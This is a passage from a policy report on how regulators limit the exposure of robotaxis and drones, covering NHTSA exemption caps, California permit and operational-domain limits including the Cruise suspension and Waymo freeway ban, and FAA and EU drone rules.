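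This is because the legal test requires NHTSA to compare the exempted car with a car that meets all the standards. Since a car that meets the standards may run any driving software, the comparison doesn't cover software. Under this test, NHTSA can check whether the Zoox car stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal, but not whether its software will decide to brake when a child runs into the road.

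The law lets NHTSA attach whatever terms it considers appropriate, and the agency holds that these can include terms for overseeing how the vehicles operate. So it accepted a driving system even though it could not make the system's safety a condition of the grant, then limited where and how the system could be used while the reports came in. This is a reasonable way to gather evidence, and better than granting or refusing the exemption outright. Its weakness is that the terms apply only to companies that need an exemption.

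### Nuro and the Cruise Origin

Before Zoox, NHTSA had granted only one Part 555 exemption for an automated vehicle. In February 2020 it allowed Nuro to build up to 2,500 of its R2 delivery robots a year for two years. The R2 carried groceries and no people, at up to 25 miles per hour. The exemption mostly covered requirements for mirrors, the windshield and the backup camera, which matter little in a vehicle with no one inside. Nuro built only a small number of R2s, far fewer than the cap allowed.

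In February 2022 General Motors asked for an exemption for the Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals developed with its subsidiary Cruise. NHTSA invited comments that summer but never ruled on the petition. In 2023 California regulators cut Cruise's fleet after a series of incidents, and in 2024 GM dropped the Origin in favour of a car based on its Chevrolet Bolt, citing regulatory uncertainty about the Origin's design as one reason. An earlier GM petition, from 2018, also ended without a decision.

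The cap of 2,500 vehicles had no effect in either case. Nuro did not need that many, and GM never got permission to build any. GM was limited by the time NHTSA took, which kept exposure at zero and so produced no evidence. A regulator that wants to learn from limited use should worry about such delays at least as much as about the size of the cap. The eleven months for Zoox were a clear improvement.

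### What the cap misses

The cap counts only vehicles made under an exemption. Waymo puts its driving system into conventional cars that keep their steering wheels and pedals and meet all the standards, so no federal cap applies to them. Sidley points out that most robotaxis and automated heavy trucks on American roads are in the same position. By Axios' count, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles by August 2026, over 70 times as far as Zoox's had since the public launch.

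If the purpose is to limit exposure to unproven software, the cap should not depend on whether a car has a steering wheel. Two companies could install the same driving system, one in a car with a steering wheel that nobody uses and the other in a car without one. The first could deploy 50,000 vehicles, while the second would be limited to 2,500 a year. The steering wheel would matter if a person were there to take over, but it is no use to a passenger in the back seat of a driverless taxi.

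The number of vehicles is only a rough guide to the miles they drive. Section 2 assumed 50,000 miles a year per car, but Zoox's cars seem to drive 29,000. At that rate, a fleet that added 2,500 cars at the start of each year would drive about 220 million miles during the two-year exemption, short of the 272 million miles without a death that would show it to be as safe as human drivers. Zoox's fleet probably grew during the year, so its mileage per car may be somewhat higher, but it is far from certain that even a full fleet would drive enough miles to show this before the exemption came up for renewal.

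Tesla is trying another way to avoid the cap. It has begun to produce the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, and had not applied for an exemption when Zoox received its own. According to Axios, Tesla is betting that it needs no permission because the Trump administration is removing the rules that block the car. Tesla could then certify the Cybercab itself, as manufacturers do with other cars. Rob Grant, a former Cruise executive, told Axios that NHTSA's statement about its limited authority helps Tesla because it puts on record that the driving system's performance is not central to meeting the standards.

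NHTSA was examining the Cybercab's certification in September 2026. The Zoox inquiry suggests this could take years, since almost three passed between the agency's first order and the demonstration exemption. If the Tesla examination took as long, it would last until 2029, and no federal limit would apply to the number of Cybercabs in the meantime unless the agency found a violation and acted on it sooner. The amended Part 555 has also made it less risky for Tesla to build Cybercabs before getting an exemption, because a later exemption could cover those already on the road.

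Zoox asked for permission and is now subject to a cap, published maps, monthly reports and a possible order to stop. Its competitors have state permits and a general duty to report crashes. If Tesla's certification stands, the next manufacturer of a car without a steering wheel will have little reason to ask for permission as Zoox did.

### Raising the cap to 90,000

Congress has considered several bills to raise the cap. The first SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed in 2017, would have raised it in stages, to 25,000 vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 after that. The Senate never passed its own version, which had lower numbers. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill led by Representative Bob Latta of Ohio, would raise the cap from the current 2,500 to 90,000. Shortly after the Zoox grant, Baker Donelson judged that the efforts in Congress had stalled for the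 time being.

A higher cap would let manufacturers spread their fixed costs over more vehicles. Zoox plans to build up to 10,000 vehicles a year in its factory, according to CBT News' *Zoox receives federal approval to deploy robotaxis*. At 2,500 a year, the factory would run at a quarter of its capacity, and the cost of the building and tools per vehicle would be four times as high. The problem is worst for companies that design a vehicle from scratch, because those that modify an existing model can spread such costs over the cars they sell to ordinary buyers. A larger fleet would also produce the same evidence much sooner and, if the cars are safer than human drivers, prevent more deaths (see section 2).

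Safety groups dispute the premise. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there is "no evidence yet that they're safe" and that she sees a bias in favour of mass deployment. Her claim about evidence is too sweeping for Waymo, which has a good injury record over a great many miles. It is much fairer for a company with 3 million miles, and the proposed cap would be the same for both.

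A single figure of 90,000 is hard to defend for that reason. The 2017 bill at least raised the limit in steps, but on a fixed schedule, so a fleet with a bad first year could have grown as much as one with a good first year. Koh and Sanguanmoo's moving cap would rise based on what the regulator had learned. NHTSA did something similar on a small scale when it limited Zoox to 50 cars until it received the first reports. Congress could set a high legal maximum and let the agency set a lower cap for each company. The agency would have to be willing to refuse a company whose factory is ready to build more cars, and Congress would have to settle how much NHTSA may ask about the software.

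The cap may disappear without a vote in Congress. Sidley reports that NHTSA is revising all eight standards from which it exempted Zoox, and that seven of the revisions are specifically about vehicles with automated driving systems. When the exemptions end, the operational authorizations, the published maps, the monthly reports and NHTSA's power to order the whole fleet to stop would end too. NHTSA would keep its ordinary powers to investigate defects and require recalls.

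A federal standard for the driving itself could replace those terms. NHTSA has begun a three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry standards consortium to help develop one, and Morrison told Reuters that the agency expects to develop the first such standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, according to Carrier Management. Sidley considers this arguably the harder task and its timing an open question. If NHTSA finishes the hardware standards years before the driving standard, companies will be allowed to sell any number of cars without manual controls during those years, with no federal rule covering how well the cars drive.

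### Caps set by states and cities

States can limit a fleet even when its cars meet every federal standard. In June 2025 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2025) gave Zoox temporary permission to carry passengers for free in Clark County, using no more than 65 vehicles, while its full application was pending. This cap and NHTSA's limit of 50 cars in use constrained Zoox in its first year. The state could set a low cap because it was granting the right to carry passengers, which is separate from the right to build a car.

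A bill in the District of Columbia would limit each robotaxi operator to 200 vehicles. A city has reasons for such a cap that NHTSA does not. Even if robotaxis never hit anyone, they add to traffic and take up kerb space when empty, and they compete with people who drive for a living. New York City froze new licences for most ride-hailing cars in 2018 for similar reasons, although those cars had human drivers and were not considered experimental.

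A cap meant to limit congestion should apply to the total number of cars, because the bill's limit of 200 per operator allows 1,000 if five companies arrive. The limit per operator does keep any one company from dominating the city, and it means that a software fault in one company's fleet can strand at most 200 cars at once. But a cap on congestion has no natural end point, because two years of safe driving, which would be a good reason to lift a cap meant to limit crashes, wouldn't show that the streets have room for more cars.

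## Limits on where and when robotaxis may drive

California decides on which roads, at what speeds and at what hours a company's robotaxis may drive, but sets no standing cap on their number. Since 2023 it has widened these limits several times, suspended one company's permits and banned another company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

### The operational design domain

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard in which the engineering society SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* follows the standard closely and includes traffic conditions in the ODD as well as roads, weather and time of day. Robotaxis are at level 4, which means that within the ODD the system does all the driving and needs nobody in the car to take over. At level 3, a person in the driver's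 seat must be ready to take over. A level 5 system would have no ODD limits.

A level 4 car that reaches the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), or develops a fault, has to bring itself to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition". Stopping is usually the safest response, but it can cause problems if the car stops in a traffic lane or in front of a fire engine.

Some limits are much easier to enforce than others. The software only has to compare the car's position with a list of coordinates to keep it inside a map boundary, but it has to recognise heavy fog to enforce a ban on driving in it. A ban on driving through roadworks is harder still to enforce, because they can appear overnight on a road that the car drove safely the day before.

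The manufacturer defines the ODD for its own cars, and that ODD becomes a legal limit when the DMV approves it. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to state the ODD in its application, list the conditions its cars cannot handle and explain what the cars do when they meet one. The manufacturer must also certify that the cars are incapable of driving themselves outside the ODD.

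The service area in a robotaxi company's app is often smaller than the area its permit allows. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo in both northern and southern California, but the company announced no timetable for most of it, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo also had permission to carry paying passengers on some California freeways from March 2024 but did not offer such rides to the public until November 2025. A company can shrink its service area overnight, or expand it again up to the legal boundary, without a new permit.

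Since July 2026, local emergency officials have also been able to temporarily close areas to robotaxis. When a fire chief or police dispatcher sends a company an emergency geofencing message, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

### Permits from two agencies

A company that wants to run a paid driverless service in California needs permits from both the DMV, for driving, and the CPUC, for carrying passengers.

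| Permission | Agency | What it allows | Main things the company has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Test drives with a trained person in the driver's seat | Ability to pay for accidents, trained test drivers |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Test drives with nobody in the driver's seat | 50,000 test miles with a driver, a safety case, training for police and firefighters |
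| Deployment | DMV | Use beyond testing, within the approved ODD | 50,000 more test miles, a safety case, data on crashes, hard braking and stranded cars |
| Pilot service | CPUC | Passengers, but no fares | A DMV testing permit and a state licence to carry passengers |
| Driverless deployment service | CPUC | Passengers and fares | A DMV deployment permit, insurance, a passenger safety plan |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. The mileage figures are for light vehicles, and heavy trucks need ten times as many miles.

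The DMV published a draft of these rules in April 2025 and closed the last round of comments on 18 December (FreightWaves, *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*). It adopted the final version on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

The required 50,000 miles is a small amount, which two busy robotaxis could drive in a year. At the human rate of reported crashes that Kalra and Paddock used, a driver would have about 0.09 crashes over that distance. A system that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 40% chance of finishing without one. Regulators can use the mileage to catch a grossly incompetent system, but the evidence that a system is safe has to come from the rest of the file.

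According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies hold permits to test with a driver, but only six have received permits for driverless testing and only three to deploy driverless cars.

To widen its limits, a company has to apply again. Seven kinds of change need the DMV's approval before the company can make them:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour above the one on the permit
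- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on weather
- a new make or model of car
- different days or hours of operation

The DMV requires each application to include an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles spread over the intended operational design domain (ODD). A company entering San Diego can therefore rely partly, but not entirely, on its record in San Francisco.

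The list does not include fleet size or software version. A company with a permit can double its fleet or replace its driving software without applying again, although either could change the risk more than an extra hour of service would. The DMV does ask for the expected fleet size as part of the safety case.

Companies with deployment permits must send the DMV their federal crash reports, along with quarterly reports on cars that got stuck on the road and on the miles each car drove. Police officers can file a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours.

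The CPUC asks companies that charge for driverless rides to submit a plan for protecting passengers. The plan covers matters such as how riders find the right car, how they reach a person during the ride, and what the company does if someone hostile approaches. The commission leaves regulation of the driving itself to the DMV.

### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, was the first company to lose a deployment permit. The permit it received in 2021 allowed its cars to operate only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. The state then relaxed the limits, and on 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour across the city. San Francisco's fire department had objected that robotaxis were getting in the way of its crews.

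On 17 August a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. Eight days after regulators had removed an earlier limit, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing Market Street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and moved the car towards the kerb to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

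When Cruise met the DMV the next day, more than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and the agency learned about the dragging from another government body. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that the staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, that a poor internet connection had interrupted it, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

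The DMV received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC also suspended the permit it had issued. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every city, and in November it recalled 950 of them to change how the software responds after a crash.

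Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff. It paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, $112,500 to the CPUC and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to federal investigators. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never carried paying passengers in California again.

Revocation worked only partly in this case. Once the DMV decided to act, the cars were off the road within hours, because Cruise ran them all itself. But the suspension came 22 days after the crash, and for 11 of those days the agency did not have the most important fact, because Cruise also controlled the recordings.

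The DMV's rules still leave part of this gap open, because the data recorder required in every deployed car only has to preserve the 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise's worst failure came after the collision, so a recorder that met only this minimum could have missed it. The 2026 rules do let the DMV demand photographs and video of any incident, and the DMV can immediately suspend a company that misrepresents safety information, as it did with Cruise.

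Halving the fleet did not protect the woman on Market Street. It made such a crash less likely on any given night, but the remaining cars ran the same software. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco using company and government figures, and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed significantly more often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often. Both companies drove in the same city, so the geofence cannot explain the difference.

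In 2023 the DMV had to rely on Cruise's agreement to reduce the company's fleet. The new rules let the DMV reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a person in the car, when a full suspension would be too much.

### Waymo's expansion

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to Police1, and brought it to California afterwards. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the sequence of approvals for its paid service there:

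| Area | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | by December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

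After the first approval, the CPUC's staff could decide on each expansion themselves. They checked whether Waymo's revised passenger safety plan met the requirements, not whether service in the previous area had gone well. The last approval took almost nine months, partly because Waymo waited two months to apply and partly because the staff wanted to know more about two problems that had come up in service: children were riding alone, and passengers could be caught in large breakdowns.

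San Diego's public transport agency protested against that expansion. It feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, and it wanted cities to have a say. The CPUC's staff replied that the DMV was responsible for driving safety and that the commission had already settled the question of local control. The DMV requires companies only to notify local authorities in writing. A later law, which takes effect in 2028, will let local authorities fine companies up to $10,000 if their cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

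The San Diego agency could point to the December 2025 power cut that darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed and cars sat in the road. A geofence makes this kind of failure more likely because it keeps the whole local fleet in one area, where a single event can affect every car.

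### What Waymo's crash studies compare

The best evidence for widening Waymo's limits is a series of comparisons with human drivers. Kusano and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, published the most detailed one in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They calculated Waymo's crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025, using the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

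The human benchmark came from police crash records for the same places, the same kinds of road and similar vehicles, corrected for unreported injury crashes. The comparison used crashed vehicles per mile, because a collision between two human drivers involves two drivers from the benchmark group, while a collision with a Waymo usually involves only one Waymo.

Among eleven types of crash, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with a reported injury than the human benchmark. Injury crashes with pedestrians were 92% lower, and those with cyclists and motorcyclists were each 82% lower. None of the eleven types showed a statistically significant increase.

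In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers insured in the same postal areas, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer cars alone do not explain the difference.

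Critics of these results point out that Waymo employees did the main studies and that the company supplied the mileage. Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised NHTSA, calculated from earlier California data that driverless cars had more non-fatal crashes per mile than people did. Much of the disagreement comes from minor bumps that human drivers often don't report. Counting only crashes with injuries avoids most of that problem, and the differences Kusano and colleagues found are too large for errors in the benchmark to explain. Philip Koopman also objects that 56.7 million miles is far too few to support any claim about deaths, and this is harder to answer.

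The studies also provide little evidence about conditions outside the ODD. The 56.7 million miles include almost no public freeway driving and no driving in snow. The studies count only crashes, so they omit incidents in which a car blocks an ambulance or drives into a closed lane without hitting anything.

### From one area to the next

Insurers face a similar problem when a driver moves to a new city, and actuaries have a standard method for it, called credibility weighting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies it to robotaxis that enter new conditions. In its simplest form, the estimated crash rate in the new city is

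Z × (the rate observed there) + (1 − Z) × (the rate observed elsewhere)

The weight Z on the new city's record is n/(n + k), where n is the number of miles driven there and k is the average crash rate divided by the variance in true rates between cities. Suppose the average is one injury crash per million miles and cities' true rates typically differ from it by about 0.5. Then k is 1/0.25, or 4 million miles, and the local record counts as much as the record elsewhere once the new city reaches that total. If the rates typically differed by only 0.25, k would be 16 million miles, and the record elsewhere would count for more until the new city reached 16 million.

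This is a sensible way to decide how much of Waymo's record in Phoenix should count in Atlanta, but it has two weaknesses. Nobody can know how much cities vary until the cars have driven in several of them, so the early expansions have the least evidence behind them. The method also transfers an average rate, while some of the problems in a new place come from situations that were rare in the old one.

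In every US state, drivers must generally stop when a school bus ahead is letting children on or off. In September 2025 somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, several of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December. By then its cars had driven more than 100 million miles, with excellent results on injuries, and no child had been hurt. That overall record could not show whether the cars obeyed a rule that applies for a few minutes on a few streets each day. The heavy smoke that led to Zoox's recall was another rare situation.

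The Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were running. Waymo declined, and the district could not force it to comply. Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, and until 2026 companies needed no state permit to run them without a driver. A newer law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless service, which the state grants mostly on the basis of a company's own statements about its cars and can withdraw. Arizona also relies mainly on companies' certifications and requires no test miles or approved map. The light rules helped Waymo start early and gather evidence that later benefited California. But where the law sets no boundary, limits on hours or areas depend on the company's agreement.

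### The freeway ban

Freeways have been the most severe test of California's limits since Cruise. Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo paused them all in May 2026 because its cars were driving into construction zones, and that in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. Waymo updated the software and resumed the rides in late July.

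On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, but nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless testing and deployment on every freeway in the state, as reported in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

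The DMV used its power to act at once against an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a condition that makes a severe injury substantially likely if the agency waits to finish its investigation. In other cases the agency has to give a company with a deployment permit 30 days' notice. The company has five days to ask for a hearing, and the DMV has to hold it within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

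The response was faster and more precise than in the Cruise case. It came six days after the first incident, compared with 22 in the Cruise case, and before anyone was injured. It covered only the kind of road where the trouble had occurred, and Waymo kept carrying passengers on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week. The DMV's authority ends at the state line, but Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in the other states, where its cars presumably run much the same software.

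California deployment permits have no expiry date, so the DMV cannot let a bad one lapse, as NHTSA can with an exemption. To get a restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied that the company has fixed the deficiencies.

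The rules set no threshold for sufficient evidence. By the rule of three, showing that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures would take about 3,000 encounters without any entry. Waymo cannot collect these with driverless cars on Californian freeways while the ban lasts, but it can still drive there with trained staff behind the wheel and simulate closures. The summer's events suggest some caution about such evidence, because Waymo judged its first fix good enough to resume rides, and a little over three months of real freeway driving showed that it was not.

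## Limits on how, where and how many drones may fly

California can examine each robotaxi company because only a few apply, but the FAA has far more drone operators to supervise. In 2025 it expected the US commercial drone fleet to pass one million by the end of the year, alongside about 1.9 million recreational drones, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The FAA therefore sets the same limits for almost everyone who flies a small drone for work, and operators need permission to exceed them.

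### The standard limits

Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations limits how, where and how many drones a pilot may fly. The FAA finalised it in 2016 and changed it in 2021 to allow some flights over people and at night, according to *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens. A drone must weigh less than 55 pounds with its load and stay within 400 feet of the ground, or of a structure it is flying around. The pilot needs a certificate, may fly only one drone at a time, has to keep it in sight and must give way to all other aircraft. Pilots may not enter the controlled airspace around busy airports without authorisation.

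The height limit keeps drones below most other traffic, though helicopters, gliders and crop dusters often fly that low. The line-of-sight rule relies on the pilot's eyesight to avoid collisions. It also limits exposure, because a small drone is hard to see from more than about half a mile away. Part 107 has no volume cap, so a company may own a thousand drones, but it needs a certified pilot for each one in the air. The cost of pilots therefore limits how many drones a company can fly and how far they can go.

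For flights over people, the FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) divides drones into four categories, mainly by how badly they could hurt someone:

- **Category 1** drones weigh 0.55 pounds or less and have no exposed blades that could cut skin.
- **Category 2** drones may be heavier, but a collision must do no more harm than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy, which is what a one-pound weight has after falling 11 feet.
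- **Category 3** drones have a limit of 25 foot-pounds. They may not fly over open-air gatherings, and elsewhere they may only pass briefly over people, unless the site is closed and everyone there knows about the flight.
- **Category 4** drones have an airworthiness certificate from the FAA, as ordinary aircraft do.

Makers of Category 2 and 3 drones must declare that their products pass a test method the FAA has accepted. The agency has accepted one from AVSS, which makes drone parachutes. These categories limit the harm from a single accident, so the FAA can do without a cap on the number of flights, which would matter much more for drones that could kill someone.

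### Leaving the envelope by waiver

The FAA can waive most of the Part 107 limits, including those on line of sight and flight over people, but not the weight limit. An applicant has to describe the operation and show that it can be done safely under the waiver's terms. For flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), the main question is how the drone will avoid other aircraft.

Most successful applicants have relied on ADS-B, which aircraft use to broadcast their GPS position. A drone operator with a receiver can see that traffic and move the drone out of the way. But a receiver can't detect a crop duster that has no transmitter, and the FAA lets some police and military aircraft fly without broadcasting. General aviation groups told the GAO that combining ADS-B with a second method, such as cameras, microphones or ground radar, would be safest. The FAA has approved each of these for at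 least one operator. The extra equipment adds weight, which can affect safety.

By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the trade association AUVSI, counted more than 657 active waivers in mid-2025, up 88% from a small base a year earlier. The work of reviewing applications grows with the number of waivers. A pipeline company may need 20 separate waivers to keep its inspections going, according to *Part 108 Explained*, by the training company Pilot Institute. The FAA does not issue BVLOS waivers for carrying other people's goods for pay, so companies that deliver packages beyond line of sight have to get a certificate under the rules for small airlines.

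One advantage of a waiver as an experiment is that the FAA can fit its conditions to the operator's evidence. But each waiver covers specific equipment, places and procedures, so a clean record under one is weak evidence that operations under another will be safe.

### Automatic approval near airports

Drone operators used to wait weeks or months for permission to enter controlled airspace because a person had to review each request. In 2017 the FAA began automating approvals with the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC).

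The staff responsible for each airport's airspace divide the surrounding area into a grid. A standard square measures one minute of latitude by one minute of longitude, which is a little over a mile from north to south. The staff give each square a maximum height, between zero and 400 feet, up to which a drone should not interfere with other traffic. The maximum is usually zero beside a runway and rises with distance from it.

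The pilot then enters a place, time and height in an app from an FAA-approved company. The software checks the request against the grid and any temporary restrictions, and if it fits, approval arrives within seconds. A pilot who wants to fly above the square's limit, but no higher than 400 feet, can ask for a manual review.

LAANC saves time because the airport's staff make the difficult judgement once and the software applies it to every later request. The grid limits height and location but not the number of drones. Ten pilots can get approval for the same square at the same hour, and they must avoid one another by sight. Approval also does not restrict the drone itself, so a pilot can usually fly it above the permitted height.

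### Fleet caps for flights nobody is watching

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules that would replace BVLOS waivers with standard permissions. Congress gave the agency 16 months from then to issue a final rule, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. On 3 December the rule was still under White House review, where it had been since 10 July, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The numbers below come from the proposal and may differ in the final rule.

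Under Part 108, drones would mostly fly themselves, and nobody involved would need a pilot's certificate. The company would be responsible for safety. A supervisor would be in charge of the operation, and flight coordinators could each watch several drones. According to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), a coordinator could send simple commands, such as a new heading, but could not fly the drone by hand. Without one pilot per drone, labour costs would no longer limit fleet size, so the FAA proposed explicit caps.

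A company could operate under a permit or a certificate. A permit would last 24 months, cover one type of work and come with these ceilings, as listed in DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025):

| Type of work | Most drones in use | Heaviest drone, with load | Highest population category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb | 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 lb | 3 |
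| Civic work under a government contract | 25 | 110 lb | 3 |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 lb | 1 |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 lb | 1 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 lb | 2 |
| Flight tests | no limit | 1,320 lb | 1 |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb | 3 |

The population categories describe places, whereas the four categories in Part 107 describe drones. They run from almost empty countryside to city centres, and the conditions accumulate. Pilot Institute summarises them as follows:

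| Category | Where the drone is | What the FAA adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than a mile from any group of 10 people | Stay 50 feet from anyone not involved |
| 2 | Within a mile of 10 or more people | No control links on unlicensed radio frequencies |
| 3 | Within a mile of 25 or more | Check flight plans against those of other drones |
| 4 | Within half a mile of 100 or more | Operating certificate |
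| 5 | Within half a mile of 2,500 or more | Detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position |

Together, the tables would limit the heaviest drones to areas with almost no people and require drones that fly over suburbs to be light. At the proposed top speed of 87 knots, a 55-pound drone has about 18,000 foot-pounds of energy and a 1,320-pound one about 440,000. Either could easily kill someone, so the injury limits of Part 107 would be no use here.

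A company that wants to fly more drones, fly heavier ones or operate over denser areas would need a certificate. It would have to run a formal safety management system, have its training programme accepted, pass validation tests and assess the risks on the ground and from lost communications. Most of the caps on fleet size would then disappear, but some other limits would remain, such as 110 pounds for a delivery drone. Unlike a permit, a certificate would not expire.

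The FAA would also approve each area of operation. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the operator would submit the area's boundaries and the approximate number of daily flights. The number of flights measures exposure more directly than fleet size does. The agency could also use it to address crowding, since the fleet cap applies to each operator separately.

Part 108 would also require operators to report the flight hours of every drone, whereas many robotaxi companies do not report how much their vehicles are used. Operators would also have to report any loss of control, any malfunction that took a drone outside its permitted area, and any damage above $500. Evidence could build up quickly. If 100 delivery drones each made 20 flights a day, they would make 730,000 flights a year, and a year without a serious accident would put an upper bound of about one in 240,000 flights on the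 rate of such accidents.

The proposal makes little use of this evidence, however. A company with 100 drones and two faultless years could renew its permit for 100 drones or apply for a certificate, which would mostly require it to show that it is well organised and that its equipment works. Those are sensible requirements for a larger fleet, but the ceilings in the table would not rise for a company with a good record. Even if the reports showed that 100 was the wrong number, the FAA would have no simple way to change it. Part 108 has the same weakness as the federal cap on exempted cars.

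### Objections to the proposal

The change could tighten limits on the operators with the strongest evidence of safe flying. The FAA would stop issuing BVLOS waivers under Part 107, and industry groups complained that holders of existing waivers had no clear way to move to the new system, as DLA Piper (2025) reported that October. Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* describes an industry meeting where participants saw a substantial gap between what the FAA already approves and what the proposal would allow. Their concerns included the population categories. An operator's record of flying safely over a town for years is better evidence about that operation than the number of people living within half a mile. The FAA could reasonably accept such a record in place of some of the paperwork for a certificate.

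Pilots of low-flying aircraft object to a different part of the proposal, the change to right-of-way rules. Drones currently give way to all other aircraft. Part 108 would require an aircraft that is not broadcasting its position to give way to the drone, except near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), from the crop-dusting pilots' association NAAA, calls this the most dangerous of the changes.

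Their objection is strong on practical grounds. A pilot can give way only to something they have noticed, and a small drone is very hard to see from a fast, low-flying aeroplane. Drones broadcast an identification signal, but DroneXL notes that crewed aircraft cannot receive it. The FAA could answer that a pilot can regain the old priority by fitting a transmitter, which would also make the aircraft visible to every drone nearby. That is a fair reason to require transmitters, but it does not help a pilot without one when a drone approaches. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on these two subjects for 14 days (*Reopening of Comment Period*).

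Part 108 also leaves questions open about drones near airports and in controlled airspace. The FAA is studying these operations, along with cross-border flights, in a programme called BEYOND Phase 2 (Daleo 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

### Risk classes in the European Union

The European Union has applied common drone rules since the end of 2020. They sort flights into three categories:

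- In the **open** category, nobody needs prior permission. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay below 120 metres and remain in sight. How close it may come to people depends mainly on its weight and design.
- The **specific** category covers flights outside those limits, including most BVLOS work. The operator usually needs permission from the national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment. For a few standard scenarios, a declaration is enough.
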